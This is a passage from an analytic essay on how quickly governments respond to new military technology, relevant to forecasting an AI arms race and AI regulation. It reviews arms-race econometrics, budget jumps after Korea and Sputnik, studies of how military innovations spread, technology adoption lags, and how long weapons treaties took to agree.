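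He left out the United States because the wars in Korea and Vietnam distorted its spending. This removed the Warsaw Pact's main rival, as he acknowledged, and also the largest sudden jumps in spending during the period. When he tried an exponential trend in spending instead, three of the four correlations were negative, so one alliance seemed to spend less when the other armed more. He set that version aside because it contradicted the reaction models. It also fit the budgets slightly worse, but even the direction of the reaction evidently depended on which trend he used.

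Ostrom and Marra (1986) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the United States. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, they modelled several steps of American budget-making and included public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They found that the United States did react to the estimate, and that this reaction directly caused a very substantial part of its spending increases after 1978. Their finding contradicted a growing body of research that, by the 1980s, had cast doubt on whether the country reacted to Soviet spending at all, although its officials routinely justified increases that way.

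In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, roughly half the rate it had previously reported. If Ostrom and Marra are right, part of the American build-up was a reaction to growth that had not happened, much as in the missile gap. To forecast American spending, one would then need to predict what the intelligence agencies will report about China, which may differ from what China does.

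Later reviews don't establish that governments generally react strongly to their rivals' military spending, but they don't rule out a reaction either. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan looked like an exception because their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted these equations fairly well. The relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers, when the new technology changed what they needed to buy.

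This lack of stable equations does not prove that inertia explains the budgets, because a researcher's choices about how to measure arms, which exchange rate to use and how long a reaction takes can each hide a real reaction or create a false one. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, add that researchers have concentrated on rivals who buy similar weapons because such races are easier to measure. If a country responded to its rival's AI with more missiles or with sabotage, the response would barely show up in these studies.

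### Why inertia looks so strong

Suppose a government wants to spend an amount S* but closes only 20% of the gap between its current spending and that amount each year. Economists call this partial adjustment:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + 0.2 × [S* − S(t − 1)].

If it spends $100 billion and wants to spend $200 billion, it will reach $120 billion after one year, $136 billion after two and about $149 billion after three. The share of the gap that remains after n years is 0.8^n. Closing half of it takes

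ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 years,

and closing 90% takes

ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 10.3 years.

Now suppose this government wants only to match what its rival spent last year. Its own last budget still gets a weight of 0.8 in the equation, and the rival's gets 0.2. A statistician who first attributes as much spending as possible to last year's budget, as Rattinger did, will find that momentum explains nearly all of it. Yet if the rival permanently spends $10 billion more a year, this government will eventually do the same, because 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1. Inertia delays the increase without reducing its final size. Rattinger's 92% and 94% are therefore compatible with either a weak reaction or a strong but slow one.

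Rattinger described another trap in a later paper, *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976). Influences that a model leaves out, such as a recession or a new government, often last for several years, so the model's errors in successive years resemble one another. If the true weight on last year's budget is a, and the correlation between successive errors is p, the estimated weight in a large sample tends towards

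(a + p) ÷ (1 + pa).

If both are 0.5, the estimate is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. The statistician will conclude that the government closes 20% of the gap each year when it really closes 50%, and that closing half the gap takes three years when it takes one. The formula applies to the simplest model, with no other variables. Very short series can instead make the estimate too low. With four observations, it can fall to about 73% of the true weight.

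Sudden changes in the level of spending can also look like momentum. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) models European government spending separately for different periods, such as the pandemic. In Italy, Spain and, less clearly, Germany, the pattern of defence spending is consistent with large shifts in particular periods and a strong pull back towards the normal level. In a model with a single normal level for all the years, those shifts would tend to look like slow drift.

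Officials also make budgets look smooth. According to Rattinger, a government agency does best by asking for a moderate increase, since a small request suggests that it needs less money and a large one invites deep cuts. The Pentagon tried to hide a real increase of 7.8% in its 1975 budget by putting more than $2 billion into a supplementary request for 1974, which made the budget appear to shrink.

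### Many small changes and a few huge ones

In the early 1990s the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology for their theory of why the same governments are both slow and abrupt. Changing a policy takes attention, agreement and votes, all of which are scarce, so officials usually leave it alone even as changing circumstances make it less suitable. When the problem finally reaches the top of the agenda, they correct years of neglect at once. As a result, many policy changes are too small and a few are very large.

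Researchers test the theory with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme changes are more common. If government action simply tracked many independent events, its changes should roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has a kurtosis of 3. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared institutions in the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found much higher values. Kurtosis also rose with the difficulty of reaching a decision. It was higher for budgets, which need agreement from many people, than for activities such as asking questions in parliament.

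The broadest budget study, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009), examined yearly percentage changes in spending categories in several European and North American democracies. Most changes were tiny. Compared with a bell curve, moderate changes were rarer and huge ones were far more common. This held for both presidential and parliamentary governments. Local budgets jumped less than national ones.

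Jones and colleagues described the distribution as a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls with its size according to a fixed exponent. The power law is less certain than the excess of large changes, which does not depend on the distribution's exact shape. That shape does matter for estimating how often the largest jumps happen. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), which two of the same researchers co-wrote, warns that the usual graphs can make other distributions look like power laws. Some jumps in such data may come from accountants moving a programme between categories. The data also cover all kinds of spending, so they do not show how often military budgets jump.

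Studies of countries that moved between democracy and authoritarian rule suggest that authoritarian governments adjust less smoothly than democracies, even though they have fewer people to persuade. This may be because news of problems takes longer to reach leaders who suppress criticism. If the same is true of China, its long periods of little change are poor evidence that large changes won't follow.

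### Korea and Sputnik

The largest jump in American military spending since the Second World War came after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, days before the 1951 fiscal year began. In April 1950, a government paper called NSC-68 had called for a large build-up against the Soviet Union, but President Truman had not agreed to pay for it.

| Fiscal year | US spending on national defence |
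|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion |
| 1954 | $49.3 billion |
| 1955 | $42.7 billion |

If the 1953 figure was roughly what the government wanted, the government closed 83% of the gap in two years, or about 59% of the remaining gap each year. At 20% a year, it would have closed only 36%.

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but US military spending in 1955 was still three times the 1950 figure, not adjusted for inflation. Inertia may explain some of this. Rattinger cites earlier research suggesting that increases made in a crisis usually stay, and that the budget then resumes its ordinary growth from the higher level. But NSC-68 had called for larger forces because of the Soviet Union, which was still a reason for the build-up after 1953, and much of the new money went to nuclear weapons and troops in Europe.

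In response to the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, in February 1958. Congress passed the law creating NASA in July, and the agency opened on 1 October, less than a year after the launch. NASA could start so quickly partly because it took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and several laboratories.

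By comparison, total defence spending rose little, from $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $49.0 billion in fiscal 1959, or about 8% before inflation. NASA's spending rose from $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, but most of that increase followed President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send people to the Moon. A forecaster would have been right to expect new agencies within a year of Sputnik, but wrong to expect another jump in military spending like the one during the Korean War.

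### Forecasting delays and jumps

Friction does not slow every response by a similar amount, so adding three years to each forecast is a poor way to allow for it. Suppose a budget has a 10% chance each year of growing by 50%, and otherwise grows by 3%. Someone who always predicts 3% will be right nine years out of ten. But average growth will be

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%,

so this forecaster will predict 4.7 percentage points too little on average. Allison's rule that next year will resemble this year can therefore have a bias of its own, in the opposite direction to the one that sceptics find in AI forecasts. The chance of at least one jump within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

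These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable yearly rate for jumps in military spending on a new technology. Still, a forecast that allows for several years of little change and a modest yearly chance of a large increase fits the budget data better than a forecast of steady growth. It is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's claim that Washington will respond late and then suddenly, though it does not support his date.

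Friction also slows the end of a build-up. In the partial-adjustment example, spending rises from $100 billion to about $167 billion in five years. If the threat then disappears and the government wants to return to $100 billion, it will still be spending about $122 billion five years later. Its stock of weapons may keep growing as spending falls, because it is still buying new ones. An arms build-up would therefore continue well after an agreement to end it, such as the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*, unless the agreement required specific cuts and the two governments carried them out.

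### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have raised military spending sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that world military spending grew by 9.4% after inflation in 2024, the steepest rise since at least 1988. Poland's military spending rose from about 2.2% of GDP in 2022 to just over 4% in 2024.

How quickly Germany responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine depends on the milestone. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces three days after the invasion, and parliament approved it in June 2022. But military spending did not surge until 2024, when it rose by 28%. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the country's borrowing limit, which made further large increases possible.

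In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to a goal of spending 5% of GDP by 2035, including 3.5% for core military spending. European members and Canada spent about 2% in 2024, so they would have to raise the core share by about 5% a year for eleven years. That would be a large but steady build-up if they kept to the schedule, and most of the money depends on budgets their parliaments have not yet passed.

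Russia spends about 7% of its GDP, or a third of its state budget, on the armed forces and other security agencies, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *When Is Enough, Enough?* The institute expects economic limits to prevent Russia from sustaining this indefinitely. Richardson's model represents such limits with its fatigue term. The institute also argues that NATO would stay ahead of Russia for the foreseeable future even if it froze or cut its spending. If so, Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably raised European budgets more by changing beliefs about Russian intentions than by changing the balance of arms. In Richardson's equations, that change in beliefs is a rise in grievance.

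American figures are easy to misread because they mix requests with money that Congress has approved. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration advertised a defence budget of about $1 trillion, 13% more than the year before. Its regular request was about $893 billion, almost the same as in 2025. Most of the difference came from a separate law of July 2025, which provided about $150 billion for defence over several years. In January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027. That increase of about half would be the largest in one year since the Korean War, but Congress would first have to appropriate the money. Even then, much of it could go to ships, missiles and pay, so a jump in the total would not by itself show that the government was responding to AI.

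## Comparative studies of how military technology spreads between states

A military budget can jump without the armed forces taking up any particular invention. To study adoption itself, political scientists pick an invention and trace which states acquired it, when they did so and how well they used it. The best-known theory comes from Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on two demands it makes. Financial intensity is the money an adopter needs, which is lower if civilian industry already makes most of the parts. Organizational capital is an armed force's ability to change its recruitment, training and ways of fighting, and some innovations require far more of it than others. Each combination yields a forecast:

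| | Little organizational change needed | Major organizational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads fast and widely, so nobody keeps an advantage for long | Flexible newcomers adopt it before established powers |
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead | Few states adopt it, and the first keeps a long lead |

A state that cannot adopt an innovation may instead look for a cheap counter to it or ally with a state that has it.

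According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz rates an armed force as having more organizational capital if it defines its main task broadly, spends more on experiments and is "young", meaning that its country recently changed regime or lost a major war. He judges how much capital an innovation requires by looking at the state that introduced it. This makes the test weaker than it looks, because he would rate a simple invention as needing a lot of capital if a flexible navy happened to invent it.

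### Battleships, carriers and nuclear weapons

Three of Horowitz's four main cases are weapons that states adopted. In 1906, Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship with a main armament made up only of heavy guns. In 1918, it completed HMS *Argus*, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck.

| Innovation | First in service or tested | Adopters nine years later | Later spread |
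|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | 11 navies | 12 by 1920 |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | 4 navies | About 15 within a century |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | 3 states | 10, one of which gave them up |

The battleship was expensive, but it needed much the same crews, careers and tactics as the ships it replaced. Brazil had one by 1910, ahead of France, Russia and Japan, because it ordered the ship from a British yard. As Rosen argued, carriers needed a new career path for aviators. Britain had the first carrier but left its aircraft under Royal Air Force control until 1939, and by then the American and Japanese navies were ahead. Nuclear weapons cost far more than either, but an air force that already flew heavy bombers could adopt them fairly easily.

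The order fits the theory, but other explanations fit it too. Navies bought the new battleships during an arms race. Carriers arrived just after a world war, when money was short, and a 1922 treaty limited the tonnage the main naval powers could build. Carrier aircraft in the 1920s were also too weak to sink a well-defended battleship, so a navy could sensibly wait. With only one or two cases for each combination of cost and organizational change, nobody can separate these influences.

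Acquiring a military technology first does not guarantee any advantage. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018) retells Horowitz's example of the French Navy, which between 1850 and 1880 was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. Disagreements within the navy kept it from building a strategy around these technologies, and Britain remained the stronger naval power. A study that dated France's response by first acquisition would rank its navy as the world's fastest to respond.

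### The dispute over suicide bombing

Horowitz's fourth case, suicide bombing, had enough data for statistical analysis. The tactic costs little, but he argued that terrorist groups with long-established methods would find it hard to adopt. Of the 233 groups he studied, 41 had used it, mostly younger ones.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case does not support the theory once the study's design is corrected. They objected to age as a measure of rigidity, because the business research behind the theory pays at least as much attention to size. They also objected to Horowitz calculating age as 2006 minus the year of founding. A group active only in 1983 would count as 23 years old and one active only in 2005 as one year old, though neither had time to grow rigid. Eighteen of the 41 adopters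 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, so they may have chosen it because of when they started, regardless of how flexible they were.

Gilli and Gilli's third objection to Horowitz is the most useful for forecasters. Horowitz assumed that all the groups had an interest in suicide bombing, so he counted every group that didn't use it as unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the army each group was fighting. With that measure included, a group's age was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in seven of nine models.

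Gilli and Gilli report in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that Horowitz, in his reply, said they had misread the theory, which draws on a wider body of management research than they supposed. Its central prediction was that groups founded before 1981, when suicide bombing appeared, should be less likely to adopt it. He reran the analysis without groups that had disbanded before 1987 and stood by his result. He also pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to motive.

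Horowitz is probably right that armoured vehicles are a poor measure of motive, but a better measure would not fix his own test. Groups founded later had seen more suicide attacks by others, so his test can't distinguish imitation from flexibility. The Gillis reject this case as evidence that organization affects how military innovations spread, but they don't deny the general claim. Without the suicide attack case, the theory rests mainly on a few histories of large weapons.

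They have also questioned whether rivals can copy advanced weapons at all. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) summarizes their argument that modern weapons need such a complex industrial base that the first state to build one may keep its lead for longer than in the past. If so, a rival could decide quickly to respond, steal the designs and still take many years to field a comparable weapon.

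### Why later nuclear projects took longer

Nuclear weapons allow a better test, because researchers have listed both the failed projects and the successful ones. The Manhattan Project took about three years from August 1942, when the US Army set it up. Later projects could draw on published physics and better equipment, so one might expect them to have been faster.

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), found the opposite. He counted 17 "dedicated" projects, meaning those to which a country's top leaders were clearly committed, and measured the time to a first test or an untested but usable weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, after about seventeen. If the ten successes had been scattered at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects being among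 them would have been

120 ÷ 19,448 ≈ 0.6%.

The seven early projects took about 49 years in total, so the hazard rate was roughly 7 ÷ 49, or 14% a year. The three later successes took about 51 years in total, which gives 6% a year. Even 6% is too high, because it leaves out the years that the other seven projects spent without producing a bomb.

Hymans blames political interference. In his account, scientists and engineers build a bomb efficiently when they have enough resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal. States with strong professional bureaucracies tend to provide these conditions. A ruler who governs through personal loyalty can easily overrule experts and promote flatterers, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he is likely to meddle. China under Mao tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target, although by this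 reasoning it should have failed. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the project's scientists from political demands. China's nuclear submarine project lacked this protection and stalled.

Hymans argues that export controls and inspections do not explain the slowdown, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. He says that enforcement was weak until the 1990s, and that inspectors did not know about Iraq's large project until the end of the Gulf War in 1991, when the slowdown was already two decades old. Lack of money does not explain it either, since Iraq spent about a billion dollars and failed, and the countries that failed were on average richer per person than those that succeeded.

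In a review of Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann thought Hymans had dismissed motive too quickly. The United States was fighting a world war when it built its bomb, while Brazil's need for one faded as its security improved. Hymans answered that he had already left out governments that were only exploring the idea of building a bomb, and that Mao's enthusiasm both helped and endangered the Chinese project.

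Gaurav Kampani stressed industry and skills. Saddam Hussein largely left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little, partly because their chief insisted on an unproven method of enriching uranium. Iraq did build missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam. Hymans says that Saddam was always a threatening presence and that control became suffocating only in 1987, when his son-in-law took over. This defends the theory but also weakens it, because by Kampani's account the project was already far behind, so interference probably made a weak project worse.

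Some of the failures are also poor evidence of how long a bomb takes to build. South Korea gave up in the 1970s under American pressure, Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Iran's project was unresolved when Hymans wrote. These are closer to censored cases than to technical failures. Hymans's figures are therefore better evidence that determined governments often fail to get difficult weapons than that management explains those failures. Still, his argument is relevant to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AI project. If political leaders took over AI companies' work and tried to direct the research themselves, their urgency could slow it down.

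### Owning drones and using them

In "Droning On" (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied which countries acquired drones between 1994 and 2011. Countries with territorial disputes, terrorism at home or greater technical capacity were more likely to acquire them. This supports the Gillis' point that a study of adoption should measure motive as well as ability. Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Fuhrmann later counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and linked much of this to China's decision to export them. A country that can buy a finished drone avoids most of the delay seen in the American programme records.

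A large drone that patrols for a day and strikes a distant target needs satellite links, bases, trained crews, analysts to watch the video and commanders who will act on it quickly. In "The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?" (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that few countries had all of these, and that even Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt advanced drones. Counting the countries that own such drones therefore overstates how many armed forces can fight this way.

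Their argument is weaker for cheap, short-range drones, which a soldier can fly by radio from a few kilometres away. These drones need much less supporting equipment, and armies at war have adopted them in enormous numbers since 2022. A single adoption lag for "drones" would combine two technologies with very different requirements.

### How long civilian technologies take to arrive

Economists have measured the spread of dual-use and civilian technologies across far more countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries, which adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives 41 years for 31 technologies. The studies share much of their data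 and method, so the three figures are not independent. These lags are also measured from invention, whereas military adoption lags are usually measured from first use.

Records rarely show the year in which a technology reached a country, so these economists infer it from how use of the technology grew. Use typically grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If telephone use is levelling off sooner in one of two similar countries, that country probably got telephones earlier. This method gave Fink and colleagues plausible and precise dates for only 57% of their combinations of country and technology.

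Average lags in their data have fallen steeply:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The fitted trend is

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820),

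which gives about 32 years for an invention of 1900 and 10 or 11 for one of 2000. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, likewise found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

Part of the fall in adoption lags is an artifact of the data. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, and only 32 of the 139 countries have usable estimates. The average leaves out censored cases, which are countries that have not yet adopted a recent technology. This can't explain the whole trend, because long lags have not appeared for personal computers even though they have been available for several decades.

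A technology's arrival in a country also differs from how intensively the country uses it. Once developing countries have a technology, they use it on average about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. They appear to have overtaken advanced economies in 4G, at 135%, but the underlying data measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it.

These averages are of little direct use for forecasting an American-Chinese AI race. Poorer countries that adopted old technologies late raise the averages, and a country counts as an adopter even if its armed forces do not use the technology. For two states at the forefront of AI, the more relevant delay is between an armed force's first use of a technology and its use throughout the force.

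### Electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied this second kind of delay. They argue that AI is more like electricity than like a weapon such as the submarine. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning it keeps improving, has many different uses and becomes more valuable as people adapt other technologies to it. American factories had dynamos from the 1870s, but electricity did not raise their overall productivity much until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged the factories around individual electric motors.

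The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been in full command of their ships at sea, and senior officers saw that radio would let people on land give captains orders. The First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson eventually forced the navy to change. The navy also lacked skilled people. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but nobody formed one until the war with Spain in 1898. Even Fiske wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

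Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces depend on a broad civilian base. Russia's army sponsored research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, but Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. In 1914 one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. German forces read Russian marching orders sent by radio and won a crushing victory. Yet Russian submarines were about as good as foreign ones. Russia's general poverty or a conservative officer corps should have held back submarines too, so the difference suggests that the weak electrical industry did particular harm.

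If AI's main military effects take forty years to arrive, as electricity's did, they might not come until the 2050s, counting from the advances in deep learning of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe present this as a possibility and note that such delays may have shortened over time. The date also depends heavily on the starting point, since forty years counted from the first AI research in the 1950s would have ended in the 1990s.

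Computers, another general-purpose technology, only partly fit their account. The US Air Force was operating a computerized air defence system by 1958, about twelve years after the first general-purpose electronic computer was unveiled, but computers took decades more to reach most military work. One important use can therefore arrive long before wide adoption, and that use alone may alarm a rival.

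### From first acquisition to effective use

The table compares the date when an armed force first had a technology with a date by which it was using that technology effectively or widely. Ding and Dafoe supply the dates for radio, electric gun firing and submarines. The row on India is based on later research by Kampani, who found that secrecy had kept the air force from preparing to deliver nuclear bombs.

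| Technology and adopter | First acquisition | Effective or wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships, Germany | 1909 | 1916: 16 of its 22 battleships at Jutland | 7 years |
| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913: substantial fleets | 13 years |
| Radio, Royal Navy | 1900 | 1914: patchy worldwide network | 14 years |
| Radio, US Navy | 1899 (available) | About 1914: full integration | 15 years |
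| Aircraft carriers, US Navy | 1922 | 1942: main striking force | 20 years |
| Radio in aircraft, Germany | 1916–18 | 1938: full equipment for the air force | About 20 years |
| Nuclear weapons, India | 1974 | Mid-1990s: deliverable by aircraft | About 20 years |
| Electric gun firing, Royal Navy | Early 1870s | 1914: central control of guns in half the battle fleet | About 40 years |

The gap was shortest for the battleship, which required the least organizational change. That supports Horowitz, but the table supports Ding and Dafoe less than one would expect. They contrast the quick spread of submarines with the slow spread of electricity, yet in the Royal Navy radio took only a year longer than submarines when both are dated from first military use. Much of their contrast comes from dating electricity from a scientific discovery. Their claim that electricity spread unevenly across the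 armed forces is stronger, because half the battle fleet had centrally controlled guns decades before aircraft had reliable radios.

Several of the gaps end in or just before a world war. War makes armed forces change faster and shows which of them can use the technology they already have. If the First World War had begun in 1920, some of these gaps might have been several years longer, even if the organizations had been the same.

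The choice of cases can also make adoption look more common or slower than it is. Horowitz studied innovations that turned out to be important, and economists mostly study technologies that spread widely. Both leave out inventions that looked promising and went nowhere, such as rigid airships for bombing cities, so a forecaster who relies on them will expect too much adoption. Historians, by contrast, are drawn to cases in which officers resisted an obvious improvement, and few write about uneventful changes such as a switch to better trucks. This makes adoption look slower than it usually is. A fairer study would list technologies when they first appeared, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow all of them.

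### Whether AI belongs with these cases

Software differs from every technology in the table. An armed force can copy a program to thousands of computers in a day, while a navy had to fit each radio by hand. The internet and 4G spread quickly partly because they used cables, masts and devices that people already had. AI may also do some of the skilled work that its adoption requires, which earlier technologies such as the dynamo could not. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI would spread quickly to many armed forces if military and civilian uses stayed close, but that the cost of computing power might restrict the most advanced systems to rich countries.

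Other delays would remain because secret networks need their own computers and approvals, commanders have to decide when to trust a system, and officers may lose authority to it, as captains did to radio. Ding and Dafoe expect these demands to vary from one use of AI to another, which is more convincing than a single date for AI as a whole. Recent digital technologies are the better reference class for software that fits existing routines, with some extra time for security and procurement. Radio and carriers are closer comparisons for AI that changes who gives orders or replaces crewed aircraft. If such a system entered service in 2026 and the gap were 13 to 20 years, it would be used effectively sometime between 2039 and 2046.

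These dates conflict with forecasts that armed forces will be transformed by 2028. An early arms race is still possible, because large purchases can frighten a rival long before the buyer's officers know how to fight with the new systems.

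## Records of how long laws and treaties take

Governments publish the dates on which they sign treaties and pass laws, so researchers can measure how long rules take more easily than how long armies take to change the way they fight. These dates are the best evidence about the second prediction in the AI debate, that governments will regulate AI quickly and together.

| Subject of the rule | First use or demonstration | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force |
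|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: use in war | 1915 | 1920 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Chemical weapons: possession | 1915 | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Nuclear weapons: international control (Baruch Plan) | 1945 | 1946 | None | None |
| Nuclear tests, except underground | 1945 | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1957 (first satellite) | 1957 | 1967 | 1967 |
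| Other weapons in space | 1959 (US anti-satellite test) | 1981 | None | None |
| Blinding lasers | 1982 (dazzling lasers on British warships) | 1986 | 1995 (adoption) | 1998 |
| Anti-personnel mines: total ban | Second World War (mass use) | 1992 | 1997 | 1999 |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | 2013 | None | None |

The median time from first proposal to signature was nine years for the seven rules that states agreed on. Entry into force took up to four more years. The proposal dates are partly a matter of judgement, because someone has usually suggested a ban before any government takes it up.

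The first efforts to ban gas weapons stalled largely for unrelated reasons. Governments had promised in 1899 not to fire gas shells, but in April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the promise did not cover. Britain raised the subject at the new League of Nations in July 1920. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the League passed it to a commission of military officers, who replied that gas was no crueller than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers, and that a ban was not a matter for them. Five naval powers then agreed on a gas ban at a conference in Washington that lasted less than three months. The ban never took effect because France objected to the treaty's submarine provisions and refused to ratify it.

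The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took effect, but it banned only the use of gas, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States signed it in 1925 and ratified it in 1975. A ban on possession took another 12 years of negotiation, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Those talks sped up after the United States submitted a draft in 1984 and Iraq used gas against Iran, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it could take effect only 180 days after the 65th ratification, which delayed it until April 1997. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

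A treaty can also remain out of force long after states sign it. States signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force thirty years later because 44 named countries must ratify it and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

The superpowers agreed more easily on things they could do without. They banned nuclear bombs in orbit, which offered them little that missiles on the ground did not. The test ban of 1963 let them go on testing underground, where they had failed to agree on inspections. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) thinks AI will be harder to restrict because it has great economic as well as military value, though this is a qualitative judgement. He notes that governments had decades to learn from the use of chemical and nuclear weapons before they agreed on comprehensive treaties. He conjectures that they will have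 less time with AI, between credible evidence that a system is dangerous and its deployment. If he is right, governments would have to act faster than they did before, but the shorter deadline alone would not make them do so.

### The Baruch Plan

Diplomats moved quickly after Hiroshima. In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission. By March, a group of American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his delegate, presented a stricter version on 14 June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls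 were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and settle the details of control later. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, but Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States with no way to check that nobody else was building a bomb. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

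Bureaucratic delay explains little of the Baruch Plan's failure. The Americans presented the full plan ten months after Hiroshima, and the Soviet government answered within a week. The two sides wanted incompatible things, and Stalin had put his own bomb project under a special committee before the Americans had proposed any plan. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer could have changed his mind. A forecaster in June 1946 who expected the plan to succeed but added five years for bureaucratic delay would still have been wrong.

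### Why blinding lasers and landmines moved faster

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of banning lasers designed to blind soldiers. States adopted a ban in October 1995, after less than two years of formal talks. At the time, no army was known to have used such a weapon for that purpose in battle. The ban is a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states can attach rules on particular weapons.

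Few armed forces had anything to lose from the protocol. The United States was developing a laser that could damage eyes and optical sensors, but it had not fielded the weapon in quantity, and no branch of its forces had built careers around it. The Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the laser in October. The protocol also covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, and it requires no inspections.

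Governments banned small exploding bullets even faster. In 1867, Russia developed a version that would burst inside a soldier's body. It did not want to use the bullet or want anyone else to have it, so it invited other governments to a conference, and they signed a ban in December 1868.

Landmines are a different case, because armies had relied on them for decades. The campaign for a total ban began in 1992. Its supporters first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus, and in May 1996 got only tighter restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to sign a total ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. The treaty came quickly because Axworthy did not wait for countries that objected. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not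 sign.

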